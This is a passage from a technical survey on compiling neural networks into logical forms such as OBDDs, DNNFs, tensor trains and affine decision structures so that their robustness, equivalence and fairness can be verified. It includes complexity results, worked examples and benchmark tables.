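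Binarised networks are hard for a different reason. They can encode any logical formula, as Baluta and colleagues showed. Goyal and Dutta give a simple construction in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2026). For a clause with three literals, coded as +1 or −1, one neuron sums the literals and adds 2, so the result is negative only if all three are false. Another neuron sums the outputs for all m clauses and subtracts m − 1, so it outputs +1 only if every clause is true. Deciding whether such a network ever outputs +1 is therefore NP-complete. Answering this question for a DNNF takes linear time, so a compiler that always turned binarised networks into DNNFs in polynomial time would prove that P = NP.

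Some input regions make the problem much easier. Goyal and Dutta consider images in which a rectangular patch has been covered. Finding a covering that changes the label is NP-complete if each pixel in the patch can take its own value, but takes polynomial time if the whole patch has a single colour, even though that colour can be any real number. As the colour increases, each first-layer neuron switches its output at most once, and later layers can change only when a first-layer neuron does. With 100 neurons in the first layer, a verifier needs to try at most 201 colours per position: the 100 switching points and one colour in each of the gaps around them. A 5-by-5 patch has 576 possible positions in a 28-by-28 image, so 115,776 runs of the network are enough to determine whether any such patch changes the label, without compiling the network.

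Networks with more than two values per weight are no easier to verify. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) studies networks that compute with limited-precision numbers. If the precision is fixed, finding a violation is NP-complete, whether the specification consists of linear inequalities or refers to individual bits. Finding a violation is also NP-complete with exact fractions. The problem can become harder when the network has exact weights and the precision is specified separately. Earlier work had shown that this version is PSPACE-hard for specifications about bits. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and most researchers believe it is larger than NP.

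### What could change

NP-hardness rules out fast compilation only if P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. The exponential sizes of de Colnet's circuits don't depend on any such assumption. If P = NP, finding a violation would be easy in theory, but those circuits would be just as large.

Some of the older size bounds in the knowledge compilation map are weaker because they hold only if the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that starts with P and NP, doesn't collapse, meaning that its levels don't all become equal from some point on. According to de Colnet and Mengel (2020), in *Lower Bounds for Approximate Knowledge Compilation*, later papers proved exponential bounds for many forms without this assumption. Darwiche and Marquis also recount a much broader result that does depend on it. Unless the hierarchy collapses, no data structure can represent every formula in polynomial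 size and still allow a quick check of whether a solution remains after some variables are fixed. This result also applies to networks, since a small binarised network can compute any formula.

Better hardware can help with both time and memory, within limits. *A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiler that splits a formula into cases by fixing some variables and sends the cases to different machines. Each machine keeps its own part of the finished circuit, so none has to store the whole circuit. Xu and colleagues tested the compiler on general problems from a model counting competition, with a limit of 15 minutes per problem.

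| Compiler | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| ordinary sequential compiler | 76 |
| distributed, 1 worker | 69 |
| distributed, 2 workers | 83 |
| distributed, 8 workers | 96 |
| distributed, 127 workers | 113 |

On some problems, the 127 workers were slower than the sequential compiler. Xu and colleagues suggest that dividing the problem disrupts the choice of variable order that lets a sequential compiler find a compact circuit. Simple queries about the finished circuit were also often slower on the cluster, because communication takes time.

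Going from 76 to 113 problems is a useful gain, but exponential growth soon cancels it. Since 127 is just under 2^7, even dividing the work perfectly would extend the equality test in its bad order by fewer than seven pairs of bits. If the intermediate diagrams are the problem, a better way of building them can help far more, as input propagation did for BNNQuanalyst.

### Circuits of small width

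Compilation is fast for circuits whose parts are loosely connected. Treewidth measures this by how closely a graph resembles a tree, and pathwidth by how closely it resembles a path. Both are based on dividing the graph into overlapping groups, arranged in a tree for treewidth or a line for pathwidth, so that every connection lies within a group. The width is one less than the size of the largest group, using the division that makes this group as small as possible.

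*Connecting Knowledge Compilation Classes and Width Parameters* (Amarilli, Capelli and colleagues, 2018) shows how to turn a circuit of treewidth k into a structured d-DNNF whose size is linear in the number of variables and exponential only in k. For each group of gates, the compiler considers every combination of values the gates could have and tracks which of these guesses the inputs have already confirmed. An earlier paper, *Connecting Width and Structure in Knowledge Compilation* (Amarilli, Monet and Senellart, 2017), puts the exponential factor at about 2^(4k). This factor is already about a trillion for a width of 10, so in the worst case the width must be very small to keep the compiled form manageable.

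A single neuron with weights of +1 and −1 fits this pattern. A circuit can read the neuron's inputs one after another and pass along a running count, which takes about log₂ n bits. The circuit's width is then a multiple of log n, so a size exponential in the width is polynomial in n.

A dense layer has a large treewidth because it connects every input to every neuron. The treewidth of such a graph is at least the number of inputs or the number of neurons, whichever is smaller. For 784 inputs and 100 neurons, the treewidth k is at least 100, so 2^(4k) is at least about 10^120.

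This method of compilation fails when the width is large, but a small circuit may still exist. Amarilli and colleagues prove matching lower bounds only for formulas without negation whose clauses are short and whose variables occur in few clauses. For these formulas, every OBDD has a size exponential in the pathwidth. The exponent in the 2017 paper is proportional to the width divided by a³d², where a is the length of the longest clause and d is the largest number of clauses containing the same variable. If both are 10, the width is divided by 100,000, which makes the bound very weak. Each neuron in a dense layer combines many inputs, so we can conclude little about dense layers from these results.

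A dense network can compute a simple function. For example, BNNQuanalyst's diagrams for its largest network were small on regions where no label changed. Whether a trained network has a small compiled form depends on the function it has learned, which can't be determined from the wiring alone.

### Accepting some errors

De Colnet's neurons have no small exact circuits. However, de Colnet and Mengel report that an OBDD can approximate any inequality of the kind these neurons compute to within error ε, with size polynomial in the number of variables and in 1/ε.

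How ε is measured makes a large difference. A weak approximation disagrees with the original function on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. Suppose the original function outputs 1 for inputs that violate a specification, and 100 of a million inputs do. A diagram that always outputs 0 is wrong on only 0.01% of the million inputs, so it is an excellent weak approximation, but it misses every violation.

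A strong approximation may disagree with the function on at most ε times the number of inputs for which the function is 1. With 100 violations and ε = 0.1, it can make at most ten mistakes, so its count lies between 90 and 110. If there are no violations, it can't make any mistakes. For any ε below 1, a strong approximation is therefore empty exactly when the specification holds. This makes it sufficient for qualitative verification, so no algorithm can compute one in polynomial time for every binarised network unless P = NP.

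The small OBDDs for single neurons are strong approximations, but combining them doesn't give a strong approximation of a network. If the OBDDs for 100 hidden neurons are each wrong on 0.01% of inputs, the combined approximation can be wrong on up to 1% of inputs. The images that differ from a given image by at most five flipped pixels make up far less than 1% of all possible images, so the approximation could be wrong on every one of them.

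Some functions can't even be approximated by small d-DNNFs. De Colnet and Mengel prove that for any error rate ε below ½, there are functions whose weak approximations by d-DNNFs all have exponential size. A constant output can match any function on at least half of all inputs, and for these functions a small d-DNNF can do hardly better. The proof again divides the circuit into rectangles and shows that each one is either small or contains almost as many wrong inputs as right ones.

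They also show that the two measures can differ as much as possible. Their example is a function that tests whether a string of bits belongs to an error-correcting code, which requires certain groups of bits to contain an even number of 1s. Very few strings belong to the code, so always answering 0 is a good weak approximation, but every useful strong approximation by a d-DNNF is exponentially large. Approximation could still work well in practice, since a trained image classifier may be nothing like this function, but there is no general guarantee.

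### Tensor trains

Another way to avoid large diagrams is to use a representation other than and/or circuits. *Tensor Decomposition Meets Knowledge Compilation* (Onaka, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) represents Boolean functions as tensor trains, which physicists and numerical analysts use to compress large arrays of numbers. For each variable, a tensor train stores two matrices, one for the value 0 and one for the value 1. To evaluate the function, a program picks the matrix that matches each variable's value and multiplies the chosen matrices in order, which gives 0 or 1.

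Any OBDD can be rewritten as a tensor train, which is a product of matrices, with at most a polynomial increase in size. Each matrix records which nodes on one level lead to which nodes on the next, so the product follows a single path through the diagram. Matrices can also add and subtract the contributions of several paths, which sometimes saves a lot of space. One example is the function of n variables that counts the 1s in its input and, if there are k of them, outputs the kth bit. Its OBDDs grow at least in proportion to 2^(0.2n), whereas a tensor train needs matrices with at most 2n rows and columns. For 200 variables, 2^(0.2n) is about a trillion, while the tensor train has at most 64 million entries.

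Onaka and colleagues prove that tensor trains support the same polynomial-time operations as OBDDs with a fixed order, including counting, negation and joining two functions with "and".

Tensor trains still depend on the order of the variables. For the equality test with all the x's first, the matrices need at least 2^n rows or columns, which is 1,048,576 for 20 pairs. A tensor train for a single neuron also can't be exponentially smaller than an OBDD with the same order. Each running total gives a row of the neuron's outputs, with one entry for each setting of the unread inputs. In the example neuron, after A and B are read, the totals 9 and 11 both give the row (1, 0), and 20 gives (1, 1). The row for a higher total has a 1 wherever the row for a lower total does, so the distinct nonzero rows are linearly independent. The matrices must be at least as large as the number of independent rows,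 so the tensor train is about as wide as the diagram. Neurons whose OBDDs are exponentially large in every order therefore have exponentially large tensor trains too.

To compile a whole network, a compiler has to join many neurons and, if it works layer by layer, eliminate many hidden bits. Onaka and colleagues prove that both operations can take more than polynomial time on tensor trains, whether or not P = NP, because the result can be exponentially large.

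## Can networks with real-valued inputs be compiled?

The circuits, diagrams and tensor trains described so far represent functions of bits. Most networks used in practice take real numbers as inputs, such as the speed of a car or the brightness of a pixel, and pass real numbers between layers, so a diagram has no bits to test. A compiler can still translate many of these networks exactly if the diagram tests linear inequalities instead, such as 3x − 2y ≥ 1.

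### One affine function per region

This works for networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common activation function that outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. A neuron is "on" if its input is at least 0 and "off" otherwise. An "on" neuron passes its input on unchanged and an "off" neuron outputs 0, so once we know which neurons are on, the whole network reduces to an affine function of its inputs, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant.

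An example network has one input x, two hidden neurons h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), and the output h₁ − 2h₂.

| h₁ | h₂ | Condition | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x < 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 ≤ x < 1 | x |
| on | on | x ≥ 1 | 2 − x |
| off | on | x < 0 and x ≥ 1 | none, since no input meets both conditions |

A decision structure for this network first tests whether x is at least 0. If it isn't, x can't be at least 1 either, so the compiler omits that test and puts the function 0 at the leaf. If x is at least 0, the structure tests whether x is at least 1, ending at the leaf 2 − x if it is and at the leaf x if it isn't.

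Suppose the specification is that the output is never negative for x between 0 and 3. A verifier checks whether the function at each leaf can be negative within the region. Only the leaf 2 − x can be negative, when x is greater than 2, so the violating inputs are exactly those above 2 and up to 3.

With two inputs, the boundary between "on" and "off" for a first-layer neuron is a straight line, and with more inputs it is a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. These boundaries divide the input space into polyhedra, shapes with flat sides. *AffineLens* (2026) defines a network's affine regions as the largest connected sets of inputs on which the network is affine. In its example of a ReLU classifier with two inputs, the border between the two classes is made up of straight pieces from many regions.

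Each path through the structure is a list of linear inequalities. If the specification is also linear, finding a violation on a path means solving a linear program, which takes polynomial time. Qualitative verification is therefore easy once the structure exists, as long as it doesn't have too many paths. Quantitative verification is harder than on an OBDD because there are infinitely many possible inputs, so the verifier has to measure volumes instead of counting. In the example, the violating inputs make up a third of the region's length. But when the network has many input variables, computing the exact volume of even one polyhedron is #P-hard.

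### Building the structure layer by layer

In *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations*, Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023) call this representation a typed affine decision structure (TADS). It is a directed graph with an affine inequality at each inner node and an affine function at each leaf. "Typed" means that each structure has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, and these numbers determine which structures can be combined.

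They build it by symbolic execution, which runs the network on an unknown x instead of a particular number. Along each path, the compiler keeps the current layer's values, written as affine functions of the original input, and the inequalities it has assumed so far. It computes each layer's weighted sums by matrix multiplication, which gives new affine functions. At each ReLU, the path splits into one branch where the neuron's value is at least 0 and stays the same, and another where it is negative and becomes 0.

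The compiler can also translate each layer separately and compose the results. It attaches a copy of the second layer's structure to every leaf of the first and rewrites the tests in terms of the original input. Suppose the example network feeds its output into another neuron, which is on when that output is at least 0.5. At the leaf 0, the neuron is always off. At the leaf x, its test becomes x ≥ 0.5, and at the leaf 2 − x, it becomes x ≤ 1.5. In general, a neuron can have a different test at every leaf, and the composed structure can be as large as the product of the two sizes.

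Composition also produces many paths that no input can follow. In the example, an input that reaches the leaf x is below 1, so any later test of whether it is at least 2 is unnecessary. Linear programming can find such paths by checking whether the inequalities on a path have a common solution. Schlüter and colleagues did this with an SMT solver, a more general program that decides whether logical formulas with arithmetic can be true.

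*Towards Formal Explainability* (Schlüter, 2025) applies the method beyond plain layers to convolution, max-pooling and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. All of these operations are affine on each of finitely many regions.

### Comparing two networks

To check whether two networks compute the same function, a verifier can subtract one structure from the other. If the second network is h₁ − 2h₂ + ReLU(x − 2), it agrees with the first up to x = 2 but then stays at 0 instead of becoming negative. Its structure has four leaves, for x below 0, from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and above 2. The verifier attaches a copy of this structure to each of the first structure's three leaves and subtracts the functions. Only four of the 12 resulting paths are reachable. The difference is 0 on three of them and 2 − x on the fourth, where x is at least 2.

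Two networks are equivalent exactly when the difference between their TADS is 0 on every reachable path. If they aren't equivalent, the reachable paths with a nonzero difference show where the networks differ and by how much. The subtraction is necessary because Schlüter and colleagues can't guarantee that equivalent networks have the same TADS, as they could with reduced OBDDs.

Small differences often don't matter, so they also test whether two networks f and g ever differ by more than a tolerance ε. For this they compute

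ReLU(f − g − ε) + ReLU(g − f − ε),

which is 0 wherever the difference is at most ε. For the two example networks and ε = 0.5, the result is positive only when x is greater than 2.5. The formula uses nothing but subtraction, addition and ReLUs, so the compiler can apply it directly to the structures.

Schlüter and colleagues tried this on two small networks with the same architecture but different training settings. Both were trained to compute a continuous version of "exclusive or". For inputs x and y between 0 and 1, the output should be close to 1 at the corners (0,1) and (1,0) and close to 0 at (0,0) and (1,1). The structure representing the difference between the two networks' outputs was about twice as large as the structure for either network, although in the worst case it could have grown quadratically. The outputs differed by more than 0.3 in only eight regions, all near the centre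 of the square.

The result changed when Schlüter and colleagues treated the networks as classifiers that return 1 when the network's output is at least 0.5. The two classifiers agreed in the centre, where the networks' outputs differed most, and disagreed mainly along the borders between the classes. Which comparison is more useful depends on whether the application uses the numerical output or the class label.

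### Robustness of digit classifiers

*The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* (Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to handwritten digits from MNIST. An image is robust if changing each pixel's brightness by at most ε never changes the label. The compiler puts the inequalities for this region at the top of the structure and removes every path that leaves the region. At the bottom it adds tests that find the highest-scoring class by comparing the first two scores, then the higher of them with the third, and so on. The image is robust exactly when all reachable paths end in the same class.

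Direct compilation worked only for small networks, because each image has 784 pixels that can vary. Nolte and colleagues therefore used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of images varies most and describes each image by its coordinates along the first few of them. Searching for misclassified images only along these directions can find violations but can't rule them out, because the other directions remain unchecked. To get a guarantee, the researchers changed the network so that it first reduces every image to these few coordinates, then classifies it with a small ReLU network trained on them.

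Verifying the small network is enough to establish robustness for whole images. If no pixel changes by more than ε, a coordinate can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values in its direction. For the first six directions, this sum is at most about 20. So if the label stays the same when each coordinate changes by up to 0.3, it also stays the same when each pixel changes by up to 0.3/20 = 0.015, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If the label does change within the coordinate range, the network may still be robust to pixel changes of up to 0.015, because reaching those coordinates may require a larger change to some pixel.

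The small networks had five layers of ten neurons.

| Inputs to the network | Test accuracy | Nodes for the region around one image |
|---|---|---|
| 2 coordinates | 46% | 51 |
| 6 coordinates | 74% | about 4,600 |
| all 784 pixels | 91% | – |

The 51-node structure was for an image of a nine. The network classified it correctly, but some paths in the structure led to other classes. Solving the inequalities on one of these paths produced an almost identical image that the network classified as a five. The 4,600-node structure was for an image of a one, so the additional coordinates may not be the only reason it is larger. Nolte and colleagues give no running times, but they describe the larger structure as still manageable.

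They also found that reducing the number of inputs about tenfold keeps the accuracy at 90%. That would leave about 78 inputs, far more than in either compiled example, so the networks they compiled were much less accurate than a user would want. The test network supplied with *affinitree*, Schlüter, Feider and Nolte's software library, is similar in size to those networks, with seven inputs and three hidden layers of five neurons.

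### Turning controllers into decision trees

Some networks have few inputs. For example, a controller for a simple physical system may need only a handful of measurements. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) converts such controllers into equivalent decision trees.

The algorithm starts with all possible inputs and uses linear programs to check whether a neuron could be either on or off. It splits the tree at that neuron's boundary only if both are possible. Once every neuron on a path is settled, it splits further wherever more than one action could have the highest score. A path ends when only one action remains.

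Their smallest example has one hidden neuron, ReLU(x₁), and three actions with scores 0.001, 0 and ReLU(x₁). The network chooses action 3 if x₁ is greater than 0.001, and action 1 otherwise. Describing it to a solver requires an extra variable z for the hidden neuron, which must be at least 0, at least x₁, and equal to one of the two. The tree's formula only compares x₁ with 0.001. The simpler formula helps because a controller acts repeatedly, and checking 50 steps ahead requires 50 copies of the formula.

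Chang and colleagues tested the conversion on two standard control problems. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine must build up momentum to get out of a valley. The controller receives the car's position and velocity and accelerates left, accelerates right or does nothing. In CartPole, the controller balances a pole on top of a cart by pushing the cart left or right. It receives the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Each conversion took less than a minute.

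| | MountainCar | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 2 | 4 |
| Controllers included (neurons per layer) | 2-1-3 and 2-32-32-3 | 4-8-2 and 4-8-8-2 |
| Starting states | at rest, position from −0.11 to −0.1 | at rest, cart position and pole angle from −0.1 to 0 |
| Question | does the car reach position 0.5 within 200 steps? | is the pole within 12 degrees of upright after 25 steps? |
| Speed-up from using the tree | up to 21 times | up to 2 times |

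These speed-ups are for a method that computes a rectangle containing every state the system could be in after one or two steps, then starts again from that rectangle. The rectangles also contain states that the system can't reach, so the method may fail to confirm a specification that holds.

Chang and colleagues also tried encoding all the steps in a single formula, which avoids this loss of precision but takes much longer. For the MountainCar controller with one hidden neuron, solving the network's formula exceeded the limit of 60,000 seconds (nearly 17 hours) beyond 38 steps. The tree's formula exceeded it beyond 64 steps, even though the tree had only three leaves. For CartPole, every controller exceeded the limit beyond ten steps. The tree simplifies the controller's description, but the solver still has to compute how the controller's decisions affect the system over time.

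The factor of 21 compares two formulas given to the same solver, which the researchers developed themselves. They left more extensive comparisons with state-of-the-art verification tools to future work. Eliminating the hidden neurons helped their solver, but a specialised verifier might have handled the original network faster than their solver handled the tree.

Evaluating the tree took longer as the networks gained layers, so Chang and colleagues suggest running the network and using the tree only for verification. Because the tree computes the same function as the network, the guarantee applies to the deployed network, unlike a guarantee for a binarised copy. This is true only in exact arithmetic, since a computer's rounding could put an input very close to a boundary on the wrong side. Other researchers use an exact tree in place of the network. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with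 Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) converts networks with one output neuron into such trees to obtain controllers that are readable programs.

### How the number of regions grows

In a layer of m neurons, there are 2^m combinations of "on" and "off", but with few inputs most of them are impossible. With one input, m boundary points divide the line into at most m + 1 intervals. With n inputs, m neurons create at most

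C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,n)

regions, where C(m,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the m neurons. For ten neurons, the limit is 56 regions with two inputs and 848 with six. With ten or more inputs, all 1,024 combinations may be possible. This is why reducing images to a few coordinates helps so much.

The next layer can divide each of these regions again, so the limits multiply. The MountainCar controller with two hidden layers of 32 neurons has a limit of 529 regions per layer, so it has at most 279,841 regions, compared with 2^64, or about 10^19, combinations. The largest CartPole controller in the table has far fewer neurons but four inputs, and its limit of 26,569 regions is about 40% of its 65,536 combinations. Chang and colleagues found that the trees grew faster for CartPole, which they attribute to the additional inputs.

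The same reasoning proves that the size of the tree is polynomial in the width of the widest hidden layer, but only if the numbers of inputs, outputs and layers are fixed. The exponent is roughly the number of inputs times the number of hidden layers, so the bound is useless for a network with 784 inputs.

Depth can cause exponential growth even with a single input. If we double the output of the example network h₁ − 2h₂, it rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 1 to 2. Feeding this output into a second copy of the doubled network gives two peaks, and each further copy doubles the number of peaks. With 20 copies, which have 40 hidden neurons in total, the output has 524,288 peaks and crosses the value 1 at 1,048,576 different values of x. Suppose the specification is that the output is at most 1. Each test can compare x with only one number, so any decision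 structure that separates the violating inputs from the others needs at least 1,048,576 tests, however the compiler merges its parts.

Merging is also less effective here than in an OBDD. An OBDD over n bits has only n different tests, and many paths can continue with the same one. In a ReLU network, the test for a neuron in a later layer depends on which earlier neurons are on. These tests use numbers derived from trained real-valued weights, so Schlüter and colleagues put the probability that two tests are identical at practically zero.

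A TADS doesn't have to test its inequalities in a fixed order. The number of different inequalities can be exponential in the number of neurons, and a diagram that tested them all in one order could be exponentially large in the number of inequalities, and so doubly exponential in the number of neurons. Dropping the order avoids this, but then one function can have many different structures.

Merging is more useful when the leaves hold only class labels. If both branches of a test lead to the same label, the test is unnecessary, even if the network computes different scores on the two sides. For a robust image, the structure shrinks to a single leaf. As with binary networks, the intermediate structures may be much larger.

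## Can a network be designed so that it is easy to compile or verify?

Ordinary training does nothing to keep a network's compiled form small, so a compiler must handle whatever network training produces. Some researchers instead choose a logical form that is easy to handle, then train a network that is certain to have it. Because nobody alters the network after training, any guarantee covers the one in use. Restricting the network to this form may lower its accuracy.

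### Training a neuron within a weight budget

*On Training Neurons with Bounded Compilations* (Kennedy, Kindo and Choi, 2023) turns the O(nW) bound on the size of a neuron's OBDD into a training constraint. The weights must be integers, and W, the total size of the weights and threshold, must not exceed a budget B. Every neuron that meets this constraint has an OBDD with O(nB) nodes.

Training usually adjusts a neuron's weights to minimise the error on the training examples. Kennedy and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard under their condition, although neither integer weights nor a limited W alone makes it NP-hard. They therefore look for the weights that make the data as a whole, features and labels together, most probable, instead of minimising the error. Their model, which resembles naive Bayes, codes features and labels as "positive" or "negative" and assumes that each feature agrees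 with the label with some fixed probability. A weight of w stands for a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−w)), so 0 means 50%, 1 means 73% and 2 means 88%.

The log-probability of the data is then a sum of one term for each feature and one for the bias, so training means dividing B units among these terms. Suppose 25 of 100 examples are positive, one feature agrees with the label in 66 examples, and another agrees in 90. The table shows the value of each term for different numbers of units, using the better of the two possible signs.

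| Units | Bias | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −69 | −69 | −69 |
| 1 | −56 | −65 | −41 |
| 2 | −63 | −81 | −33 |
| 3 | −80 | −107 | −35 |

The best division gives one unit to the bias, one to the first feature and two to the second, for a total of −154. With hundreds of features and a limited budget, the algorithm adds the features one at a time. For each possible budget, it tries every number of units for the new feature and looks up the best division of the remaining units, which it has already computed. This takes O(nB²) time.

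With inputs of +1 or −1, the resulting neuron outputs 1 when x₁ + 2x₂ is at least 1, which happens exactly when x₂ is +1. A budget of one unit, assigned to the second feature, would have given the same outputs. The budget therefore limits the diagram's size but can greatly overestimate it, since this diagram needs only one node.

A neuron trained this way usually classifies less accurately than one trained to minimise errors. To recover some of the accuracy, Kennedy and colleagues first train a neuron without a budget and then fit a budgeted one to the probabilities it implies. They also allow weights in steps of 1/k, which they multiply by k before compiling. They tested this on all 45 pairs of MNIST digits, with 784 black-and-white pixels per image. Average accuracies were roughly between 90% and 98%. Finer steps made the diagrams larger but reduced the accuracy loss relative to the original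 neuron from a few percentage points to nearly zero. Cutting off digits of the weights, as Shi and colleagues did, gave lower accuracy and much larger diagrams.

For the neuron that tells fours from nines, W was 179 after scaling, so at least 605 of the 784 pixels must have a weight of zero. Kennedy and colleagues used its diagram to find how close the weighted sum can come to the threshold, which matters if hardware changes the weights slightly. Deciding whether any input comes within a given distance of the threshold is NP-complete for neurons in general. For a budgeted neuron, the compiler can decide this if it is changed so that a path ends at 1 when its final total is within that distance. None of the 2^784 possible images lies exactly on the threshold, and the average distance is 13.35.

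All these tests concern single neurons. For a whole network, Kennedy and colleagues suggest giving every neuron a budget, compiling each one and combining the diagrams. But de Colnet's permutation example showed that small weights in every neuron don't guarantee a small combined diagram.

### Networks made of logic gates

Logic gate networks have no weights at all once training is over. Each neuron reads two bits and outputs one, using one of the 16 possible functions of two bits. Four of these are versions of "and", four are versions of "or", two test whether the bits differ or match, four pass on one of the bits or its negation, and two are constant. The trained network is already a circuit. The example neuron from the earlier sections, for instance, is

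f = (A ∧ B) ∨ ((A ∨ B) ∧ ¬C),

which takes four gates, since "(A ∨ B) and not C" counts as one.

Gradient descent can't choose between gates directly, because it works by making small changes and there is nothing between an "and" and an "or". During training, each neuron therefore computes a weighted average of the outputs of all 16 gates, and the bits become numbers between 0 and 1, interpretable as probabilities. For inputs p and q, "and" becomes pq and "or" becomes p + q − pq. Training adjusts the 16 weights, and afterwards each neuron keeps only the gate with the largest weight. The network has a block of output bits for each class and assigns an input to the class whose block contains the most 1s.

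The usual rule of keeping the gate with the largest weight can pick the wrong gate. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron with weight 0.4 on "pass on A", 0.3 on "pass on B" and 0.3 on "A or B". For the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, it outputs 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1. These outputs are closest to those of "A or B", but the rule picks "pass on A". Rüttgers and colleagues instead train four numbers per neuron, one for each row of its truth table, and round each to 0 or 1. This also cuts the model's size during training by a factor of four.

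Even if every neuron puts nearly all its weight on one gate, the rounded network can be much worse than the best available one. Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, proves that this can happen even when the network was optimal before rounding. Small rounding errors can add up over many gates. For an input of 0, a chain of 1,000 gates, each with weight 0.999 on passing its input on and 0.001 on the constant 1, outputs about 0.63 before rounding and 0 afterwards. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact Boolean Networks*, reduce the damage by rounding the early layers during training, so that later layers can adapt.

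A bad choice of gate costs accuracy but can't make a proof wrong, because the verifier checks the rounded network.

### Why a circuit of gates still needs a solver

A trained logic gate network is already a logic circuit, but usually not a tractable one. In the four-gate circuit above, A ∧ B is true for two of the eight inputs and (A ∨ B) ∧ ¬C for three. Adding these counts gives five, but the neuron outputs 1 for only four inputs. The circuit is not deterministic, because both sides of its final OR are true for A=1, B=1, C=0, so that input is counted twice.

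Repairing such a circuit can be impossible in practice. De Colnet's permutation test on a 100-by-100 grid can be built from about 60,000 two-input gates, but every DNNF for it is far too large to store. Two-input gates can express any logical formula, so finding a violation in a logic gate network is NP-complete in general, as it is for binarised networks. A verifier must either compile the circuit further or give it to a solver.

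Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, used a SAT solver to verify their networks. They trained networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates each on tables of personal data and checked two specifications that compare pairs of inputs. Global fairness requires that if the network is confident about one person, anyone who differs only in a sensitive attribute such as gender or ethnicity gets the same label. Global robustness requires the same for people whose numerical features differ slightly. Confidence is the share of 1s in the output that belong to the winning class.

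The formula contains two copies of the network, one for each person. Each gate becomes a few clauses. For example, c = a ∧ b becomes "c implies a", "c implies b", and "a and b together imply c". To count the 1s in each output block, Kresse and colleagues add a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparisons that moves all the 1s to the front, so that the kth sorted bit is 1 exactly when the block contains at least k of them. Further clauses require that the two people are similar, that the confidence for the first is above a threshold κ, and that the labels differ. If the solver finds no solution, the specification holds for that κ. Repeating the search with different values of κ gives the lowest safe threshold to within 0.05.

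| Data set | Examples | Features | Classes | Fairness searches finished within 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 16 | 2 | up to 100 gates per layer, and one network with 150 |
| Adult (income) | 46,033 | 7 | 2 | all |
| Law School | 21,982 | 9 | 2 | all |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 60,798 | 8 | 3 | all |
| Adult, five income brackets | 195,665 | 7 | 5 | all |

Every query took less than ten seconds for a COMPAS network with 300 gates per layer and a German Credit network with 50 gates per layer. On Adult, most of the difficulty came from counting the output bits. Enlarging only the last layer made verification much slower, while enlarging only the earlier layers had little effect. However, the network with the larger last layer was also more accurate (83.4% against 82.6%).

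Each numerical feature is coded as a row of bits, and each bit records whether the feature has reached one of several increasing values. The robustness specification allows up to ε of these bits to change. Searches generally took the longest with ε = 1. With ε = 4 or 5 on the two-class Adult data, the solver found a safe threshold, but no possible input reached it, so the guarantee covered no inputs. Kresse and colleagues did not test local robustness, which concerns the neighbourhood of one given input, but they cite earlier work by Benamira and others that verified it for a related type of network.

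It is hard to tell how much of this success is due to the gates. Kresse and colleagues point out that earlier work on ordinary networks for Adult and German Credit, with similar accuracy, found violations or timed out but never proved fairness. But that work had no confidence threshold, so it required fairness even for borderline decisions, which a network is less likely to satisfy. The networks were also small and had few features. The solver only determines whether an unfair pair exists. Counting such pairs would require a model counter or a compiled form, and Kresse and colleagues tried neither.

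### Are logic gate networks accurate enough?

On the tables of personal data, networks made of such simple parts don't seem to be less accurate than ordinary ones. Even the smallest networks that Kresse and colleagues trained were about as accurate as the ordinary networks in an earlier verification study, or more so, except on COMPAS, where somewhat larger networks were needed to match them.

Images are a harder test. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) describes networks that learn which neurons to connect. They reach similar accuracy to earlier networks, which used fixed random connections, with almost 50 times fewer gates. *LILogic Net* (2025) and Wang and colleagues also train the connections. *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses small trees of gates that move across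 the image like the filters of a convolutional network. The table compares results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Tiny-ImageNet (photographs from 200 classes).

| Data set | Source | Accuracy | Gates before simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* | 98.92% | 16,000 |
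| MNIST | Park and colleagues | 99.10% | – |
| MNIST | Wang and colleagues | 99.41% | 520,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | *LILogic Net* | 60.98% | 256,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Park and colleagues | 70.28% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Wang and colleagues | 72.67% | 2.33 million |
| SVHN | Park and colleagues | 77.00% | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Park and colleagues | 13.35% | – |

The objection is now weak for handwritten digits. These networks are far more accurate than the binarised ones that BNNQuanalyst compiled, which reached at most 87% on MNIST. The objection still holds for colour photographs. Rüttgers and colleagues cite a convolutional logic gate network from 2024 that reached 85% on CIFAR-10 with fewer than 29 million gates, but ordinary convolutional networks passed 90% more than a decade ago. Wang and colleagues also leave the largest models from the 2024 work out of their comparison, because those models contain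 layers that compute with ordinary decimal numbers and so aren't Boolean networks. A verifier that works only with bits couldn't handle those layers.

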